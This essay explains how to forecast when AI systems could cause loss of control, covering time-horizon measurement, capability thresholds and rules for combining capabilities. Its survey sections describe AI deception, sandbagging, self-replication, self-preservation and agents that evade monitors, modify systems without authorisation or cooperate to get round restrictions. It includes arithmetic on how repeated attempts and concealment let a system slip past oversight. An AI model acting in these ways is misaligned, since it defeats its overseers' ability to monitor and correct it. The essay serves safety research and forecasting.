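# Forecasting when AI becomes dangerous if the danger needs several capabilities at once

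## Loss of control, capability thresholds and time horizons

Forecasts of dangerous AI estimate when AI systems will become able to cause a particular harm. Researchers and governments often discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the systems they have built. In many accounts of how this could happen, a system would need several abilities at once. It would have to work for long stretches without help, break into computer networks, know enough about its own situation to tell a test from real use, and deceive its overseers. Researchers have years of measurements for some of these abilities and very few for others. To date the danger, forecasters therefore have to specify which abilities it requires and how much of each, estimate when each will arrive, and work out when all of them will be present together.

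### What counts as loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, uses "loss of control" to mean that one or more AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The last condition matters most because it separates a lasting failure from an incident that engineers fix within a week.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers developers' duties under the EU AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two definitions in a playbook for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the Safety Report requires that there be no clear way back, while the Code does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. If an AI agent copied itself onto outside servers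 and engineers deleted the last copy ten days later, that could count under the Code. It probably would not count under the Safety Report if the engineers could see all along how to end it. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about AI progress and still give different dates, because one of them is forecasting a worse event.

These two definitions have the broadest consensus, and the rest of the literature is more varied. According to Stix and colleagues, some researchers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than humans and others to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Experts also disagree on which abilities are required. The playbook offers a scale instead of another definition. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of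 control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The Safety Report's definition covers the strict cases and, on a natural reading, the worst of the bounded ones. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries are exact.

They also deliberately did not specify which capabilities, in what combination and at what level, would lead to loss of control, so a forecast has to make assumptions about this.

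### Thresholds and crossing dates

A threshold is the level of one capability that a forecaster assumes a given harm requires. The crossing date is the date the capability first reaches that level.

For example, a forecaster might assume that a dangerous system must be able to finish software projects that would take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and succeed on half of them. The 160-hour threshold is a judgement about what the harm requires, and another forecaster could defend 40 or 1,000 hours. Tests can measure how far today's systems are from the chosen threshold, but they can't determine what it should be.

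The threshold also needs a success rate, a type of task and a population of systems. The population matters because a company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, so the capability can cross its threshold before any published measurement shows it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that people arguing about timelines often mean different milestones. Thresholds that leave any of these details open cause the same confusion.

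### How a time horizon works

The best-known measure of progress in a single capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates time horizons.

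To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, so it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

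Then the model tries the same tasks, six independent runs at each, inside software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring and correct the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, p(t) is the probability that the model completes it, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and b are the values that best match the record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the term in brackets is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which (t / h)^b equals one quarter.

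Take an invented model with h = 2 hours and b = 1:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a flatter curve, b = 0.5, the 50% horizon would stay at two hours and the 80% horizon would drop to seven and a half minutes. A forecaster who thinks a harmful operation has to be reliable should therefore set the threshold at 80% or higher, which gives a later date. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

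People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works; AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The people used for comparison are new to the task, more like freelancers than like someone who knows the project. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success can vary between them. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The figure covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score automatically, and horizons differ in other domains.

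The standard fit assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling adds the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold jumps. Models passed through the easier range only a few years ago, which may explain some of the speed of the historical trend. This is a reason to trust the long average less, though it doesn't make the recent trend wrong.

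### Where METR's software horizon stands

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

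The first four rows are from METR's January 2026 release of version 1.1 of its task suite. They predate March, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. The last row is from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because, as Lee explains, the suite had few tasks that were hard enough for it. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

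Six months later, METR replaced the suite with one that has longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying coverage by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. This is the most recent figure, but it is second-hand and Faisal gives no interval for it. He also says that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so METR is less certain how long its tasks take people. I'd treat 40 hours as a rough central value with a wide band around it.

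The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months (196 days) for models from 2019 to 2025. On version 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives about 3.6 months (about 110 days) for the November update. A later start date alone more than halves the doubling time in METR's January numbers.

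*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports the same conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

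How well METR's time horizons apply to real work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. For real work done with 80% success, it estimates a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. His estimates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap is expected, since an employee who knows the codebase needs far less time than METR's newcomers do. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

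### From a horizon to a date

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold follows from one line of arithmetic:

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours, the threshold is 160 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. The ratio is 10, log2(10) is about 3.3, and 3.3 doublings at four months each take about 13 months.

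With the November figures instead, a 40-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the same threshold is only two doublings away, so it is reached about seven months after the model's release.

The formula assumes that the doubling time will stay the same. METR defends an exponential trend because it fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. That is a fair reason to start with an exponential, but the pace could still change next year.

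Even if the exponential holds, the wait depends heavily on the inputs. With METR's three doubling times from January, going from 16 to 160 hours takes about 10 months at 89 days, 14 months at 131 days and 21 months at 196 days. With a four-month doubling time, reaching 160 hours takes five months from the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 (66 hours) and 20 months from the bottom (five hours). If the threshold refers to real work inside a company, Naam's factor of 33 adds five doublings, or about 20 months at the same rate, and more if the gap keeps growing as he argues.

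Because a single date hides all of this, a better forecast gives the probability that the capability has crossed its threshold by each date. As a small example with invented weights, suppose the present horizon is 8, 16 or 32 hours and the doubling time is three, four or seven months, with all nine combinations equally likely and the threshold still at 160 hours.

| Months from now | Combinations that have crossed | Probability |
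|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 18 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 24 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| 36 | 9 of 9 | 100% |

The middle combination still gives 13 months, but a third of the probability falls within the first year and a ninth falls beyond two years. Someone planning safeguards needs to know about the early third. The last row reaches 100% only because the list of inputs is short. A real forecast would leave some probability for a much slower trend, or for a threshold that models never reach.

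## What it means for danger to require several capabilities together

The formula above estimates when one capability will cross one threshold. Forecasting a danger that requires several capabilities also takes a rule for combining them, which forecasters often don't state. Given the same crossing dates, one rule can put the danger 18 months later than another.

Here, a pathway is one route to harm. Its required set contains the capabilities that must all be past their thresholds for that route to work. The joint crossing date is the first date on which every capability in the set is past its threshold.

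### Four ways capabilities can combine

Suppose a forecaster has estimated these crossing dates, which are invented:

| Capability | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | June 2026 |
| Cyber skill | January 2027 |
| Long autonomous work | March 2027 |
| Persuasion | December 2027 |
| Deception of overseers | September 2028 |

The strictest rule, an AND, is that the harm needs all five capabilities. Perhaps the system has to notice when people are watching it, break out of its developer's network, work alone for weeks, win over a few people and hide its plans throughout. The danger then arrives with the last capability, in September 2028, however early the other four arrive. The next section examines this rule.

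In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that beat every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, yet they think it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. This does not amount to a strict AND condition, because it ranks systems by how hard they are to control and sets no threshold for any of the three properties.

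A harm can also have several pathways, any one of which is enough, so its requirements form an OR of ANDs. Suppose a system could escape by hacking, which takes cyber skill, long autonomous work and deception, or by talking an employee into giving it access, which takes situational awareness, long autonomous work and persuasion. If the hacking pathway opens in September 2028 and the persuasion pathway in December 2027, the danger date is the earlier joint crossing date, December 2027.

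Sometimes a system becomes dangerous once it has enough of the listed capabilities, whichever ones they are. Overseers might cope with a system that has one or two of the five but not with one that has any three. The danger date is then the third-earliest crossing date, March 2027. This rule is shorthand for an OR of ANDs, because five capabilities form ten groups of three and each group is a pathway.

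Finally, strength in one capability may make up for weakness in another. The date of danger then depends on how far each capability is above or below its threshold, not only on when each one crosses. Suppose two capabilities are each scored as a fraction of their threshold, so that a score of 1 means the threshold has been reached. At the start of 2027, autonomy is at 0.8 and rises by 0.6 a year, while deception is at 0.3 and rises by 0.4 a year. Autonomy crosses in May 2027 and deception in October 2028, so if danger requires both to cross, it begins in October 2028. If the average of the two scores only has to reach 1, danger begins in late November 2027, when deception is still at 0.66. If their product has to reach 1, it begins in early January 2028. Uneven scores lower a product more than an average, but in this example the product gives a date only about six weeks later than the average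 does, and almost nine months earlier than requiring both to cross.

| How the capabilities combine | Date of the danger | In the five-capability example |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needs all of them | Latest crossing date | September 2028 |
| Any of several sets will do | Earliest joint crossing date | December 2027 |
| Any three of the five will do | Third crossing date | March 2027 |
| Strength makes up for weakness | First date on which the combined score is high enough | Depends on the levels as well as the dates |

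### Which capabilities belong in the set

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three factors that must all be present for loss of control. AI systems would have to develop capabilities that could undermine human control, have a propensity to use them that way, and be deployed where they have the access and opportunity to cause harm. Only the first factor is about capabilities, so forecasting when AI systems will have them gives the earliest date at which loss of control becomes possible. The other two factors may delay or prevent it.

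They list seven relevant capabilities:

- agentic capabilities, the capacity to make and carry out plans autonomously with a wide variety of tools
- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its context, such as knowing that it is in a test
- oversight evasion, which means circumventing or disabling monitoring
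- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to make and maintain copies or variants of itself

They say this list is not exhaustive and report that experts "do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities" loss of control would require.

They add that a system would have to use several capabilities in combination, in sequence and over long periods in the real world, which a list of abilities does not show. In February 2026 they judged that current systems could not do this. It is harder than passing separate tests. If a plan has five steps and a system succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it cannot retry a failed step. To complete the plan half of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 87% of the time. Thresholds that look reasonable for each capability separately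 can therefore be too low for the whole set.

Stix and colleagues focused on conditions that people can set directly: a system's deployment context, its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and the actions it is authorised to take. They did not specify which capabilities danger requires, but these conditions also change which ones are needed. For example, a system authorised to move money or change a power grid's settings does not need the hacking skills to break in.

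In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed published threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could come about. They extracted eight properties that they describe as necessary for loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Reward hacking means exploiting a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that produces good results in training and bad ones elsewhere, which can happen even when the designer specified the reward correctly.

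Calling all eight properties necessary is probably too strong. According to the paper's own summary, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account rests on advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, while Ajeya Cotra's rests on a model that understands its situation well enough to fake good behaviour during training. Anthony Aguirre's rests on the autonomy, generality and intelligence of the Singapore example. Each account requires a different set of properties, so if even one describes a workable route to danger, a property that appears only in the others is not necessary. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation also look like alternatives, since either could leave a system with goals nobody intended. The eight properties make more sense as members of several overlapping sets.

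Uuk and colleagues assess the evidence for each of the eight properties separately and do not combine them into an overall estimate. They write that nobody knows whether a system with all eight would be enough for loss of control, and that no validated model specifies how the properties combine. Their evidence comes from 19 empirical studies of models available up to mid-2025, which they rated on how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and how far the result would carry over to real use. They judged six properties "weakly plausible" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". Autonomous replication was "speculative" because one study supported it and another gave evidence against it. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely.

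The verdict on situational awareness reversed when the same studies were scored more generously, and newer evidence also goes against the original verdict. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also found high situational awareness in their tests. They divide loss of control into three factors, which they call misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and split these into 13 aspects:

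- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the cost of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm.
- Monitoring evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitoring itself.

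The three lists overlap in part:

| Ability or tendency | Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting alone | Agentic capabilities | Agency | Autonomy |
| Misleading people or monitors | Deception | Strategic deception | Deception, sandbagging |
| Knowing its own situation | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
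| Changing minds | Persuasion | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| Copying itself | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication | One test within autonomy |
| Disabling oversight | Oversight evasion | Not listed | Sabotage |
| Inferring people's beliefs | Theory of mind | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hacking | Not in the list of seven | Not listed | Cyber capability |
| CBRN knowledge | Not listed | Not listed | CBRN threats |
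| Unintended goals | Separate factor, propensity | Goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking, self-preservation | Five motives |

Five rows appear in all three lists in some form. Adding further requirements to those five, such as hacking and CBRN knowledge, can delay the forecast date for meeting them all but cannot bring it forward. The last row needs different treatment because it is a tendency. Capabilities usually grow from one model generation to the next, but developers can train a tendency down, so a model may show it and its successor may not.

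### A score that multiplies the factors

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, combined their three factors into a single number. They tested the 13 aspects with 29 tasks and scored each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. They tested autonomy with sub-tasks of self-replication and a benchmark of real software repairs. To test situational awareness, they asked models to identify their stage of development and to find monitoring scripts in their environment. They measured sandbagging as the drop in a model's accuracy when the prompt gave it a reason to underperform.

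They averaged the tasks into a score for each aspect, then the aspects into a score for each factor, and multiplied the factors:

LoC = M × C × E

The score is the product of misaligned motive (M), capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), to reflect "the joint presence of all three factors". If any factor is zero, the score is zero.

When no factor is zero, though, a high factor can make up for a low one. A model with M = 0.2, C = 0.9 and E = 0.5 scores 0.09, and so does a model with M = 0.45, C = 0.4 and E = 0.5. Averaging within a factor allows even more of this compensation. A model with CBRN knowledge of 0.7, autonomy of 0.7 and cyber capability of 0.1 averages 0.5, the same as a model at 0.5 on all three. If a pathway required cyber skill, the first model could not follow it, but its capability score would not show that.

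Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across 13 models from several developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model that scored about 0.55 on each of the three factors would get 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe all of these scores as below a level that might enable loss of control, but they do not say what that level is.

To test whether the score predicts anything, they built 400 test cases in contained environments. The cases covered four kinds of risk: agents that modify AI systems without authorisation, agents that undermine competing agents, agents with hidden objectives, and agents that cooperate to get round restrictions. Each kind had five scenarios with 20 variants per scenario, and every scenario combined one aspect from each factor. An agent counted as failing only if it both carried out the harmful objective and got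 past a monitor running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

Across the 13 models, the overall score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With each model-scenario pair as a separate point, the correlation was 0.57, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four kinds of risk. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about 71% across models and a third across model-scenario pairs. With only 13 models, the standard 95% interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the five Qwen models are not independent of one another.

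This is decent evidence that short component tests can rank models by how they behave in longer simulations, but weak evidence for the AND form. Huang and colleagues report no comparison of multiplying the three factors with adding them or taking the lowest. When scores vary over a narrow range, adding and multiplying tend to rank models in nearly the same order, so a sum might have done about as well. They also built the conjunction into the outcome by counting a case only when an agent both did the harm and escaped the monitor. Some component tests resemble the outcome too. The sabotage score, for example, is the rate at which a model evades a monitor while completing a risky task. Huang and colleagues list the finer interactions among the factors as an open problem.

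These results suggest that danger depends on more than capability, so a single capability trend line would miss part of it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it was more prone to act against monitoring. Models also scored higher on recognising a monitor than on acting against it, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Turning on extended reasoning in the Qwen models raised their motive scores by 18 to 33%.

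The study provides little evidence about dates. The correlation compares existing models with one another and gives no growth rate for any factor. It would be the same if every score were twice as high, so it can't be used to locate a threshold. No one can convert a 30% failure rate against one fixed monitor in a simulation into the probability that people would permanently lose control of a real system. To use the score in a forecast, a researcher would need it for successive generations of models, plus a reason to think that a particular value is dangerous.

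### Substitutes for a missing ability

Critics can object that the AND form is too strict, because a system that lacks one of the required abilities may find a substitute for it.

Tools are the most obvious substitute for a missing capability. Uuk and colleagues point out that dangerous properties may rely on ordinary abilities, such as running code, navigating a computer or searching the web, which existing evaluations do not systematically account for. A system with modest cyber skill can run attack software that others wrote. Money can also buy some abilities. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite projects named Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can act with a high degree of autonomy and even earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

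People can also help a system undermine control, so it may not need every capability itself. An employee with the right password, for example, makes hacking unnecessary. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that someone deliberately directs a system to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. They add that some users who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on ethical grounds.

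A group of AI systems can also have all the required abilities even if no single system does. In Huang and colleagues' cooperation scenarios, agents worked together to get round restrictions that none of them could easily have overcome alone, and one Qwen model failed 22% of these cases.

Many attempts can make up for low reliability. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 200 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A threshold of 50% or 80% success would then be far too high.

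A substitute for a missing capability opens another pathway to danger, with thresholds of its own. Using someone else's attack software still takes enough skill to choose it and adapt it to the target. A human helper has to exist, have the right access and be willing, and the system may need persuasive skill to recruit one. A group of agents needs to coordinate without the monitors noticing. Repeated attempts lower the reliability the system needs but raise its need for concealment. Suppose the system keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody catches it, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing it, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is about 17%. If the chance of exposure is 0.5%, its chance of succeeding rises to about 67%.

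If a person directs the operation from beginning to end, that person is in control, and the event is misuse of AI rather than loss of control. Loss of control in the Safety Report's sense requires the system to end up operating outside anyone's control, so at some point it has to manage without human help.

Adding pathways answers the objection if there are only a few possible substitutes. Forecasters can then write the danger as an OR of ANDs, where any one of several sets of capabilities is enough. If they leave out a pathway, their date may be too late, and a later section works through this effect with numbers. Adding pathways is a weaker answer if a little more of one capability can always make up for a small shortfall in another. No list of pathways would then be complete, and a combined score would describe the danger better than separate thresholds. Nobody has shown which case is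 closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs by harm. For example, knowing more chemistry doesn't help an agent that can't stay unnoticed for an hour, but an agent that lacks the money to get access to a server can use persuasion instead.

### Smaller losses of control need smaller sets

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The capabilities a system needs increase mostly with persistence. A "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, may take little more than an agent with broad permissions that makes a bad decision. In a "bounded" loss of control, the system has to be hard to stop, for example because it has copied itself to many machines or because a hospital or bank depends on it. In a "strict" loss of control, the system has to defeat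 every serious attempt to regain control, which could take most of the abilities in the table above.

Small losses of control require fewer capabilities than large ones, so they come first. In 2026, developers reported several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised limits but people could still stop them. These small losses of control show that some of the smaller sets of capabilities are already complete, but they don't indicate when the larger sets will be complete.

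Some pathways to danger may not require deception or bad motives. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, or it could be a malfunction in a system with no unintended goals. For a malfunction, the relevant threshold may be how much infrastructure people have handed over to the system.

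Loss of control could also come gradually. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe how AI systems could slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This would seem to require systems good enough for people to keep delegating to them, and perhaps no hacking or replication. Uuk and colleagues excluded such passive routes from their review, and the Safety Report's section on loss of control also leaves them out. The lists in the table describe active loss of control, so the joint crossing date of any set of capabilities drawn from them can't be used to forecast the gradual kind.

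### Thresholds that depend on the defences

A threshold for concealment depends on who is monitoring the system and with what tools, whereas a 160-hour time horizon means the same thing whatever defenses are in place.

Huang and colleagues measured a small version of this effect. They told the monitor that one Qwen model's best evasion methods were deception and persuasion, then ran the 400 cases again with the model's abilities unchanged. The failure rate fell from 48% to 37% in the scenarios where agents undermine competitors, and from 22% to 17% in the cooperation scenarios.

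The average over all four kinds of scenario fell only from 32% to 30%. The improvements alone would have lowered it by about four points, so the failure rate must have risen in at least one of the other two kinds. This could be noise, or the monitor may have paid less attention to evasion methods that nobody had warned it about. Better defences can raise the threshold on one pathway and lower it on another.

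Improving defences can change a forecast date substantially. Suppose a model's ability to hide is 20 points below its threshold on some scale and gains 10 points a year. If defences stay fixed, it crosses the threshold in two years. If better monitoring raises the threshold by 5 points a year, it crosses in four years, and if the threshold rises by 10 points a year, it never crosses. A single upgrade can also reverse a crossing. If a new monitor raises the threshold by 15 points, a model that has only just crossed falls below it again and takes another 18 months to catch up.

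Defences can also get worse. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including for safety evaluations, and that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. If the overseeing model misses things a person would have caught, concealment takes less capability, so a system that could not have hidden its behaviour last year may be able to do so this year without any new ability.

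## Why the last capability to arrive sets the date

Suppose for now that a forecaster knows every crossing date exactly. If a harm needs all n capabilities in a required set, and their crossing dates are T1 to Tn, the joint crossing date is

T = max(T1, T2, …, Tn)

All n capabilities are past their thresholds only once the last one has crossed its threshold.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 analysis by METR, notes in a footnote that AI became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, and at poker between 2017 and 2019. A harm that required superhuman play at all three would have become possible only about 20 years after the first superhuman chess engine.

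If a harm has several pathways, each has its own maximum, and the date of the danger is the smallest of these:

D = min over pathways of (max of the crossing dates in that pathway)

In the earlier five-capability example, the hacking and persuasion pathways both needed long autonomous work, so neither was possible before that capability reached its threshold in March 2027. If every pathway needs a particular capability, the danger can't arrive before that capability does. Forecasters can agree on this earliest possible date even if they disagree about which other capabilities are needed.

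The maximum rule assumes that a capability stays past its threshold after crossing it. If better monitoring pushes one back below, the joint crossing date is the first day on which all of them are past their thresholds at once, which may be later than the maximum. The date also depends on whether a single system must have every capability. Suppose one company's model is the first to cross on cyber skill, in January, another company's model is the first to cross on persuasion, in March, and no single model does both until June. The date is March if the two models could cause the harm together, but June if one model has to do everything. In the second case, the maximum rule gives March, which is only the earliest possible date.

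### A worked example with three capabilities

Take an invented required set of three capabilities, each measured by a time horizon. The earlier formula for a single capability gives these waits:

| Capability | Growth needed | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10-fold | 4 months | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| B | 80-fold | 4 months | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| C | 3-fold | 20 months | 1.6 | 31.7 |

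All the capabilities will have crossed their thresholds in about 32 months. C crosses last, even though it is the closest to its threshold today. The gap between the doubling times is plausible, since METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software and about four months for software tasks.

The next table shows each horizon as a percentage of its threshold.

| Months from now | A | B | C |
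|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.25% | 33% |
| 12 | 80% | 10% | 51% |
| 24 | 640% | 80% | 77% |
| 32 | 2,560% | 320% | 101% |

A overtakes C after about nine months. B overtakes C just before month 24, when both are at roughly three quarters of their thresholds. B then needs less than two more months to reach its threshold, while C needs eight. For almost two years, anyone who ranked the three by distance from their thresholds would have put B last.

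Which capability arrives last therefore depends on both the size of each gap and each capability's growth rate. B doubles five times in the time C doubles once, so C takes as long to grow threefold as B takes to grow 243-fold (3^5). B needs to grow only 80-fold, so it arrives first. If C had needed to grow only 2.4-fold, the two would have arrived at about the same time.

### What moves the date

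Faster progress in A would not move the date. If A's doubling time fell from four months to two, A would cross its threshold in under seven months, but the set would still be incomplete until month 32. Slower progress in A would not delay the date either unless its doubling time rose above 9.5 months, because A crosses about 18 months before the last capability. B crosses only six months before it, so a doubling time of just over five months would make B the last to arrive.

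Any delay to C delays the joint crossing date by the same amount. Speeding up C brings the date forward by the same amount too, but only until C crosses as early as B. If a breakthrough halved C's doubling time to 10 months, C would cross at about month 16, but the set would not be complete until B crossed at month 25. The joint crossing date would therefore come only six months earlier, even though C crossed 16 months earlier.

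Mistakes about thresholds also matter more for C. If the true threshold is twice as high as the forecaster assumed, the capability needs one more doubling. For A or B that adds four months, which is too short a delay to change the joint crossing date. For C it adds 20 months and moves the joint crossing date from month 32 to month 52. A factor of two is a small disagreement in this field, so it makes sense to check the threshold of the slowest capability most carefully.

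Other fields have similar rules. In agriculture, the "law of the minimum" holds that the scarcest resource controls a plant's growth, just as a barrel holds only as much as its shortest stave allows. Justus von Liebig usually gets the credit for the law, from 1840, but Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues (2009) point out in *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* that Carl Sprengel published the essence of it in 1828. In project scheduling, the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the finishing date. A's 18 spare months are what planners call "float", the time a task can lose without delaying the project. Unlike a barrel's staves, capabilities grow, so a forecast has to allow for B being the furthest behind today but C being the last to arrive.

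METR also concluded that the date when AI research and the wider economy are automated will likely depend on "the rate of progress on the last skills to be automated". It had data on few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from January 2026, the host Daniel Filan told Rein, a METR researcher, that if AI needed five skills to take over its own improvement, the difference between having four and having five would be "huge". Rein called this a legitimate concern, but replied that METR's tasks are diverse, so results on them should correlate with skills that METR does not test. That would be reassuring about a skill that grows in step with the tested ones, but not about C, which improves steadily at a fifth of the speed.

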